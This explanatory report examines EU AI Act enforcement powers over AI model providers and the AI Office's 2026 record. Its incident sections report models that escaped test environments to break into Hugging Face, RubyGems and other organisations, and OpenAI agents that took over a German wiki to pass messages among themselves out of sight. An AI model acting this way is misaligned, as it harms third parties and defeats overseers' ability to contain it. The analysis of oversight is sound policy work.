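| Request for information | Article 91 of the Act | None; the Commission sets the deadline |
| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 of the Act | None; the Commission sets the deadline for access |
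| Order to change, restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Article 93 of the Act | 10 working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent |
| Opening of formal proceedings | Article 5 of the implementing regulation | None |
| Reply to the preliminary findings | Article 7 of the implementing regulation | 21 days |
| Access to the Commission's file | Article 8 of the implementing regulation | None; access starts after the preliminary findings |
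| Fine | Article 101 of the Act | None, and the Commission has no deadline |
| Court challenge | EU treaties | Two months to bring a case |

The Commission doesn't have to take every step. If documents alone prove a breach, for example, it can fine a company without testing its model.

### Asking for documents

A request for information can cover the documentation that every provider must keep, the extra material on systemic risk, and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The deadline could be three days or three months, but the Commission must consider the company's interests when setting it, and can extend it if the company asks in time and gives good reasons.

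The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send one if the panel needs the information for its work. A company's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a "simple request" without risking a fine, and the Commission needs a formal decision to compel an answer. The AI Act makes no such distinction, so the Commission can fine a company for ignoring any request under Article 91.

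### Testing the model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the company's answers don't show whether it complies. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate the risk itself, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. This second kind of evaluation doesn't require a request for information first, which could save weeks. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its consent.

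The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies what access it wants and by when. The implementing regulation allows for much more access than a customer has. The right-hand column gives examples of how evaluators might use each kind of access.

| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model thousands of test questions automatically |
| Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | Retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, then measure what it can do |
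| Source code | Check how the company's filters and training methods work |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the company protects the model against theft |
| The system's internal state | Look for signs that the model recognises a test and behaves differently |
| Everything the company's staff can use | Test versions without the filters that customers get |

The company must not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, such as a cap of a few questions an hour, and the Commission can set a minimum speed. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. With logs, the company could see which dangers the evaluators were testing for and train the model to do well on those tests. But logs also help a company notice theft, and the weights of a leading model are a likely target.

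When the Commission published its draft in March 2026, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the access rules. It argued that staff-level access is an inconsistent standard because it varies from company to company, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). It wanted the Commission to ask only for necessary and proportionate access, and complained that companies could not contest the terms before they had to comply. The final version still allows staff-level access but requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a company could argue that a test of its copyright policy doesn't justify handing over the weights. The regulation provides no special procedure for settling that argument before the deadline.

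The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, pick people from a standing list drawn up after an open call, or use the EU's normal procurement rules. Before appointing an expert, it must check whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one, going back at least 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and follow security rules. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if it finds that the expert isn't independent or can't protect confidential information.

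These checks could make good evaluators hard to find. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and that many of these evaluators gained their experience working with the companies. METR, for example, had free use of Anthropic's models for its recent study. The Commission would have to consider any contract behind that arrangement, although a past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

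### Orders to change or withdraw a model

*Article 93* of the AI Act lists three kinds of measures. The Commission can tell a company to comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, such as those on documentation and copyright. It can require the company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but they are orders in practice because the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

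The first kind of order doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, so the Commission can't use it to make a company improve a poor risk assessment. It has to evaluate the model, fine the company for breaking Article 55, or use its power to restrict the model. The only specific condition on that last power is that the measure must be "necessary and appropriate", but a court would probably want strong evidence before it upheld a withdrawal.

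In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. A recall could mean switching off customers' access to a model that runs on the company's own servers. It would achieve much less if anyone can download the model, because the company can't control copies on other people's computers.

On 11 September 2026, after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

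The company normally has a right to be heard before the Commission gives an order. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extends the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement rules to model providers. Those rules, in the version from EUR-Lex (2024), guarantee at least ten working days to comment before any "measure, decision or order". If the matter is too urgent, the authority can act first but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. A company could argue that the ten days also apply to a decision demanding access to its model, which would partly answer AI & Partners' complaint.

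A company can avoid an order by offering commitments. If it proposes ways to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour and the Commission makes no finding of guilt. Commitments are probably the quickest way to get real changes from a company willing to negotiate. But the Commission might accept vague promises, and Christoph warns that other companies would then conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation.

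### From formal proceedings to a fine

The Commission can demand documents, test the model and order changes before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings adds no new powers of investigation, but the Commission does it when it may want to impose a fine.

The Commission must next send the company its preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach and the evidence. The company has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the March draft (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The reply can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 40,000 words in total. Supporting evidence can go in annexes that don't count towards the limit.

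After receiving the findings, the company can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents cited in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. A small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but can't share what they read with the company. The file might contain a competitor's training methods or a customer's account of a cyberattack.

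Disputes about confidentiality could easily use up the 21 days. The outside lawyers have a week to ask for a version of a document that their client may read. If the Commission wants to disclose information that its owner considers secret, the owner has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. A company that lost time to such disputes would have good grounds to ask for longer to reply.

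No law sets a deadline by which the Commission must then decide. If it finds no reason for a fine, it must close the case. It can reopen the case if the company gave it false information or broke its commitments, or if the risks from the model change significantly. A far more capable new version could therefore lead the Commission to reopen an old case.

If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review it. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the EU treaties, a challenge doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so a company that wanted to keep selling a model despite a withdrawal order would have to persuade the Court to suspend the order during the case.

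The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The five years start again each time it sends a related request for information, asks for access to the model, invites the company to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time in court. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sent a request about it on 1 March 2031, it could still impose a fine until 1 March 2036. Further requests could extend this to 1 October 2036 at the latest. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

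These generous limits stop companies from escaping a fine by dragging out an investigation, but they don't make anyone act faster.

### The fast route

Interim measures are urgent orders that the Commission can give before it opens formal proceedings. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows them only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the company appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act.

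The regulation's only example of what the Commission can order is keeping a model off the market. The Commission could presumably also order the company to take milder steps, such as cutting off the model's internet access or suspending a dangerous feature. If there is no time for the usual ten working days of comments, the order could take effect at once.

The Commission applied a similar test in a competition case against Meta. In October 2025 Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's service for businesses. It later let them back in for a fee, which the Commission considered as bad as a ban. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position, and rivals could suffer serious and irreparable harm before the case ended. The Commission gave Meta five working days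 to restore free access.

This was the second such order under the current competition rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* says such orders are rare because the legal threshold is high, and the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* calls the burden of proof fairly high. Meta said it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Ordered by EU to Halt WhatsApp Curbs on AI Rivals* (2026).

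The test for AI models is easier to meet in one respect, because the damage must be serious but need not be irreparable. But the evidence will usually be harder to get, since the facts about a new model may exist only on the developer's servers. Even in the Meta case, where the new policy was public, the Commission took about six months from opening the case to issuing the order.

The legal basis for interim measures is also weaker than in competition law. The AI Act doesn't mention them for general-purpose models. It lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine, and the Commission gave itself the power to impose interim measures in the implementing regulation that contains those arrangements. A company could argue that blocking a product is too important to count as a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that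 Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only explains how to do so in an emergency. The Commission's argument seems reasonable, but no court has considered it.

It is also unclear what happens to a company that disobeys an interim measure. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93, but doesn't explicitly cover interim measures. The Commission might have to present the interim measure as an Article 93 measure as well, or fine the company for the original breach. Under competition law, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for disobeying an interim measure, and impose daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

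Read literally, Article 5(3) covers only the period before the Commission opens proceedings. If the danger becomes urgent after that, the Commission may have to rely on Article 93 instead.

### What evidence would justify an urgent order?

A sudden jump in capability does not itself violate the AI Act. If METR reported that a company's models were improving five times as fast as before, the report might help show that the matter was urgent, but the Commission would still need evidence that the company had neglected a duty. It would also have to show that the Act applied, which would be easy for a model on sale but difficult for one that only the company's staff could use.

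The company's own documents would probably be the best evidence. Suppose a company promised in its safety framework to install much stronger protections against theft before any of its models could do most AI research without human help. In April 2027 an employee tells the AI Office that a model already on sale can do this and that the company hasn't installed the protections. The Office could demand the latest test results and security records within a week. If they confirmed the employee's account, the company would appear to be breaking its duties under Article 55 to reduce systemic risks and protect the model. The risk of theft would make the case urgent, and an order could follow in days.

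Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build products on other companies' models. Whistleblowers may matter most when a model's capabilities jump suddenly, since outsiders might not notice for months. An incident report or the Office's own tests could also provide evidence, but a full evaluation would be slow unless the Office already had access to the model.

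If the company had installed every protection it promised and reported the change promptly, the Commission would struggle to show a breach, even if the model were just as powerful. The Commission could argue that the remaining risk was so great that the company had failed in its duty to reduce it, but the company would reply that it had followed the plan it sent to the Office. The Commission would be on safer legal ground if it evaluated the model and then ordered further protections under Article 93, which requires a serious concern about the risk but no breach. The emergency power is therefore more useful against a careless company than against a careful one whose technology is advancing too fast for anyone to control.

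### How large can a fine be?

Under Article 101, the 3% ceiling applies to the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, and the alternative of €15 million applies if it is higher. For a company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion, the calculation is:

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover (about 11 days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €20 million in annual sales could in theory be fined three-quarters of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

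The same maximum fine applies separately to refusing a request for information, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, ignoring an order under Article 93, and denying access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to answer a request or refusing access, but the European Commission's text of Article 101 has no lower maximum. A lower maximum would give companies a reason to obstruct the Commission. Under it, the company in the example could refuse access, be fined at most $500 million, and perhaps avoid a $1.5 billion fine for whatever the evaluators would have found.

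A company that breaks a duty and then lies about it could presumably be fined twice, since these are separate offences. The Act doesn't say whether the combined fines can exceed 3%. It also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally grow each day until a company complies, but Article 101 sets no rate for them and doesn't clearly allow the Commission to impose them.

To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the breach was intentional or negligent. It can set the fine below the maximum, and must weigh the gravity and length of the breach and any commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice.

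The maximum fine depends on the preceding year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's sales. The Act doesn't say which year "preceding" refers to, but the natural reading is the year before the decision. On that reading, if turnover rises from $20 billion in 2026 to $50 billion in 2027, a decision in December 2027 could carry a fine of up to $600 million, or just over four days of the company's 2027 sales. A decision a month later, in January 2028, could carry a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

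### Would the fine deter a company in a race?

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the company with $50 billion in turnover believes that the first company to automate AI research will win $1 trillion. The table shows how much a breach would have to raise the company's chance of winning to be worth the risk.

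| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine | Break-even improvement in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 billion | 0.15 percentage points |
| 50% | $750 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 10% | $150 million | 0.015 percentage points |

Even a certain fine would be worth paying if skipping a month of safety tests raised the company's chance of winning from 20% to 21%. The value of the prize is invented and could be wrong by a factor of ten, but a small improvement would still cover the fine. With a prize of $100 billion, the company would break even if its chance of winning rose by 1.5 percentage points.

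The fine is a much better deterrent for duties that take little effort to meet. Writing a model report or answering a request for information takes some staff time and hardly slows down research, so few companies would risk $1.5 billion to avoid it. A company might still take that risk if an honest answer would expose something that could lead the Commission to restrict the model. Higher fines would help only up to a point. The GDPR allows up to 4% of turnover and the EU's law on online platforms up to 6%, but 6% would still be only $3 billion for this company.

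Losing the European market would be a bigger threat than the fine. If the company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, or $10 billion a year, withdrawing all its models would cost it $1.5 billion in sales in about eight weeks. An order against a single model would cost less, especially if customers could switch to another of the company's models. A withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model, so the company would know that the Commission was reluctant to order one.

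A company that expected to have a Superhuman AI Researcher within a year might accept even this loss. It could stop selling in Europe and keep using its best model for research in the United States.

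## What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and there was no public sign that it had ordered a change to a model or imposed a fine. The first cases could open in December or January against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

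| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | RubyGems, a software registry, suspends new registrations during an incident involving OpenAI's agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| Late July | Anthropic says its models reached three outside organisations |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
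| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has reported an incident on a German-language wiki |
| 11 September | Researchers reveal the RubyGems incident, and the Commission warns that it could recall models |
| 18 September | Google discloses that a Gemini model reached three companies |
| 12 October | News agencies report that OpenAI and Anthropic have received formal requests |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing cases against both |

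### The cooperative year and the new channels

According to EUbusiness, the Commission promised in 2025 that the AI Office would work closely with providers for the first year, especially those that signed the Code of Practice. The Office seems to have done so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes its approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative".

In May 2026, OpenAI volunteered access to its technology, while the Commission's talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, the American radio station KFGO reported. In June, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The EU gained access to these two leading models apparently without a formal order. But because ENISA focuses on cybersecurity, its tests may reveal little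 about whether a model could automate AI research.

By the time its powers began, the AI Office had also opened three channels for people who think a company is breaking the rules. Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, according to the European Commission, but only for AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that developed its underlying model. People who work with AI companies can report violations securely through the Whistleblower Tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel, which 高 notes they can use to complain about technical documentation, copyright policies or cybersecurity.

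None of these channels clearly suits an independent researcher who finds evidence that an unreleased model has attacked someone. Outside researchers uncovered two of the incidents that became public in the following weeks.

The Office also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, to help with testing and evaluating models.

### The July incidents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models had escaped from a test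 and reached part of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Anthropic similarly disclosed later in July that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

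OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, as Herbosch notes.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. On 26 August, Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman said the same day that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission gave the same figure on 1 September but did not name the companies.

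Some of the questions were about safety and security. Virkkunen said the main aim was to find out how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. That covers the physical protection of computers as well as cybersecurity. The Commission also wanted to know:

- how much access companies give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

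Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

The other questions were about copyright and training data. Many providers had published very little or nothing about their training data, although they must publish a summary of it. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

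Probably fewer than 30 companies had to answer questions about dangerous models. Euractiv reports that 30 companies received questions about copyright, while The Star reports that 30 received requests in total. Few companies develop the most advanced models, so on either account most of the 30 were probably asked about copyright and training data.

Some important companies may have received no request in August. Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Cornelißen cites a report by Agence Europe that most requests went to companies not yet in informal talks with the Office.

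This is a reasonable way for a small office to use its time, since it can informally ask the companies that already answer its emails. But the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request and not for one given in an informal conversation, so the companies that cooperated most were under less legal pressure to be accurate.

According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and fine the company if it still doesn't answer. The copyright questions could lead to a fine sooner than the safety questions, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, while the Office needs experts and perhaps its own tests to show that a company's risk assessment is inadequate.

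Mätzler concludes from the requests that the Office now expects companies to have worked out whether their models count as general-purpose or carry systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

### The incidents that came to light in September

A second case involving OpenAI began to emerge at the end of August. Researchers found that the company's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring. They wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before saying anything publicly.

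On 7 September the Commission said that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki incident, but would not say when it was filed. The date matters because such reports are due "without undue delay". OpenAI may have met this duty before the public knew anything if it filed in June, but if it waited until September, it may have reported only because researchers had found the posts. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the incident, but the Commission's statement is better evidence.

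Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also complained about the quality of reports. He said they were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

Four days later, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, a registry where programmers download Ruby software. This happened in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site to get internet access for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

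A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about the incident by then and was in contact with the company.

| OpenAI incident | When it happened | When it became public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki | Spring 2026 | Late August | Filed by 7 September |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | 11 September | None by 18 September |
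| Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16 July | Filed, but the date is not public |

The missing report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the threshold for a "serious" incident is unclear. A four-day freeze on registrations at a software registry is much less harmful than a death or a power cut. But many companies build their products with software from registries like RubyGems, so malicious files there could spread widely. If the incident was serious enough, and OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, the Commission could argue that the failure to report continued past 2 August and that it can fine OpenAI for it.

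Even so, the EU's reporting duty goes further than US transparency laws. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events. In mid-September, OpenAI published the voluntary framework it had promised for disclosing incidents, along with further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions. Johnston wanted legislation instead, because a voluntary framework covers only the company that adopts it.

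On 18 September, according to Soares, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating them as part of the test. Three of the leading developers had now failed to contain their models in similar ways, which suggests that the whole industry has a problem with such tests. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model.

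### The Commission's warning

The Commission's language became much harsher on 11 September, the day the RubyGems incident became public. When asked about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He described the Act as "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models.

As Regnier said, the Commission had all these powers, but it had publicly used only the mildest, the request for information. It had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received one. It also declined to say which versions of their models were available in the EU, although this information could help determine whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises software teams to make sure they can switch to another model.

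### The October requests

The scientific panel, which advises the AI Office, held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. According to the European Commission, it also discussed how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Recursive self-improvement is the process behind the forecasts for 2027. The meeting took place about three weeks before METR finished its study of Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and most of its members are academics.

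Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the Office's security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. In August, Virkkunen had described the security questions mainly in terms of theft.

A few days later Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of formal requests for the first time, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

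Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily. According to Stanciuc, the Office asked for further details of the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Harm to a European organisation would make it easier for the Commission to justify acting against an American company over a test that probably took place in the United States.

In the same interview, Virkkunen said that companies' warnings about the dangers of AI might partly be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That reaction is natural, but it could lead companies to describe the dangers of their models less frankly in the confidential reports the Office depends on, if they expect the Commission to treat a frank description as a reason to keep a model off the market.

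### The planned cases

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources said the cases could open in December but might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies" from both companies.

The two accounts are compatible, since officials can prepare a case while still reading the answers. The Commission could also decide the answers are good enough and open no case. It had still not opened proceedings by 6 December, when Stanciuc's article appeared.

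Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing, and opening proceedings would force the Commission to take a position, which the companies could challenge in court. The reported plans do not include Google, even though its model did much the same as Anthropic's. Google disclosed its incident about two months after OpenAI did, so the Office may have had less time to look into it.

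### How long each step took

The exact date of the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic is not public. Stanciuc dates them to October, and Virkkunen had confirmed them by 12 October, so the table uses an assumed range of 1 to 12 October. The assumed range for the opening of any proceedings is 7 December to 31 January.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Powers begin | First requests to any company | 22 days |
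| OpenAI admits the Hugging Face break-in | First requests to any company | 34 days |
| OpenAI admits the Hugging Face break-in | Request to OpenAI | 72 to 83 days |
| Request to OpenAI | Formal proceedings, if they open | 56 to 122 days |
| OpenAI admits the Hugging Face break-in | Formal proceedings, if they open | 139 to 194 days |

The AI Office took only 22 days in August to send its first requests to more than 30 companies on several continents, even though much of Brussels is on holiday that month. It had clearly prepared the questions in advance.

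The Office responded more slowly to the Hugging Face incident. The Commission could not have sent OpenAI a formal request in the first 12 days after the company's admission, because its powers had not begun. But it then waited another 60 to 71 days while it relied on documents that OpenAI provided voluntarily, which proved insufficient. The Office could avoid most of this delay next time by sending a formal request with a short deadline as soon as it learns of an incident. The Act doesn't require it to try an informal approach first. This might make companies less open in informal talks, but OpenAI's voluntary documents were not enough anyway.

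These figures also leave out the time before anyone outside a company learns of an incident. RubyGems suspended registrations on 12 May, but researchers did not publicly link the incident to OpenAI until 11 September, 122 days later. If the AI Office learned of OpenAI's role from the researchers, it waited longer for that information than it later took to question OpenAI about Hugging Face.

Early cases usually take longer than later ones because officials have to settle the procedure and the legal arguments for the first time. The Hugging Face case was also unusually difficult because it involved unreleased models and happened before the Office's enforcement powers began. The Office should handle a similar incident in 2027 faster, unless several happen at once.

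### Does the Commission have "everything in place"?

In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, backed the call. Asked about the proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had taken the proposal more seriously in an annual speech to the European Parliament, promising to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology.

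Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the August requests "a necessary first step" but wrote that requests "are not enough to enforce the AI Act". Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, called existing safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate" and said that even staff at AI companies feel powerless to control the pace of change.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, agrees with the Commission that its legal powers are sufficient. But he wants the Commission to give the AI Office the political backing, resources and technical expertise "to act immediately", and he wants clearer rules with fines large enough to discourage irresponsible companies.

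The record up to early December supports Uuk and Benifei more than the Commission. In four months, the Commission has publicly used only its power to request information. It has powers it could use immediately against a released model, but the summer's incidents happened in tests, where its legal position is weakest.

Some of the Office's work may be having effects that outsiders can't see. The Commission told Euractiv that it was discussing planned changes to alignment and control techniques with OpenAI and other leading developers. If OpenAI improved its test environments at the Office's request, the public might not find out. OpenAI published its new incident-reporting framework days after the Commission's warning, but also after weeks of bad press, so it is hard to say how much credit the Office deserves.

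Benifei's demand for expertise is the easiest to meet, since the Office can already call on outside experts. But it is still working out how to do some of the testing. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, presumably meaning that evaluators work inside the company that develops the model.

Political backing is harder to secure because it depends on people outside the AI Office. The first two cases would be against large American companies, and President Trump has already threatened tariffs over European technology rules.

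## How long would the regime take to mature, measured against the forecasts?

If the AI Act follows the pattern of earlier EU technology laws, the Commission will impose its first major fine on a model provider in 2028 or early 2029, and an EU court will probably rule on it in 2030 or 2031. Both would come after a jump in AI capability in 2027, but years before one in 2040. The AI Office could still test a model or issue an urgent order during 2027, and either might do more good than a fine.

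### Five tests of maturity

The table breaks maturity into five tests and shows how far the AI Office had got by early December 2026.

| Test | What would meet it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The duties clearly apply to every leading model, including those that only staff use | Partly met |
| Reports | Every leading company has sent a full year of reports, and the Office has checked them | Partly met |
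| Evaluation | The Office has tested a model after ordering the company to give access | No public sign of it |
| Decision | The Commission has fined a company, ordered changes to a model or made a company's promises binding | Not met |
| Court | An EU court has upheld such a decision | Not met |

The extension for earlier models ends on 2 August 2027, and the duties will then apply to every general-purpose model on sale in the EU. Whether they also apply to models that only the developer's staff use will probably remain disputed until a court rules or lawmakers amend the Act.

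The Office has received reports but is still trying to establish basic facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an article from the news outlet Rapporteur on the Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the companies had not reported them all, although the Act only requires them to report serious ones.

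Checking the reports is harder than collecting them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own reports. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computation a company used and how its models did in safety tests. The first full year in which companies report under threat of a fine ends in August 2027, so the Office could finish checking that year's reports in late 2027 at the earliest.

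The EU cybersecurity agency tested two leading models in September, but the companies apparently gave access voluntarily, so the tests don't meet the evaluation criterion. Voluntary tests may produce equally good results, but they don't show what would happen if a company refused access.

### How long earlier cases took

The best comparisons are two recent laws that the Commission also enforces against large technology companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the most powerful companies, called gatekeepers, can treat their customers and competitors. The table also includes an early case under the GDPR. Its DSA dates come from a list of enforcement actions that the Commission updated on 6 November 2026.

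| Case | Start | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite (DSA) | 22 April 2024 | 5 August 2024, binding commitments | 3.5 months |
| Google in France (GDPR) | 25 May 2018, first complaint | 21 January 2019, €50 million fine | 8 months |
| Apple and Meta (DMA) | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025, fines of €500 million and €200 million | 13 months |
| Temu (DSA) | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026, €200 million fine | 19 months |
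| X (DSA) | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025, €120 million fine | nearly 24 months |
| AliExpress (DSA) | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026, €550 million fine | 28 months |
| Facebook and Instagram (DSA) | 30 April 2024 | None by 6 November 2026 | over 30 months so far |

The French data protection authority fined Google less than eight months after the GDPR took effect. The case was about how clearly Google explained its use of personal data, and officials could investigate much of that by setting up a Google account on a phone. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020, only 25 months after the law took effect.

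The Apple and Meta cases were quick by the Commission's standards. It opened them on 25 March 2024, according to Telecomlive's *Breaching Digital Markets Act*, the same month the companies' duties became binding. It sent its preliminary findings that June and July, according to European Interest's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act*. Apple had stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Meta had made users choose between paying for Facebook and Instagram and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. Both practices were public, so the dispute was mostly about the law.

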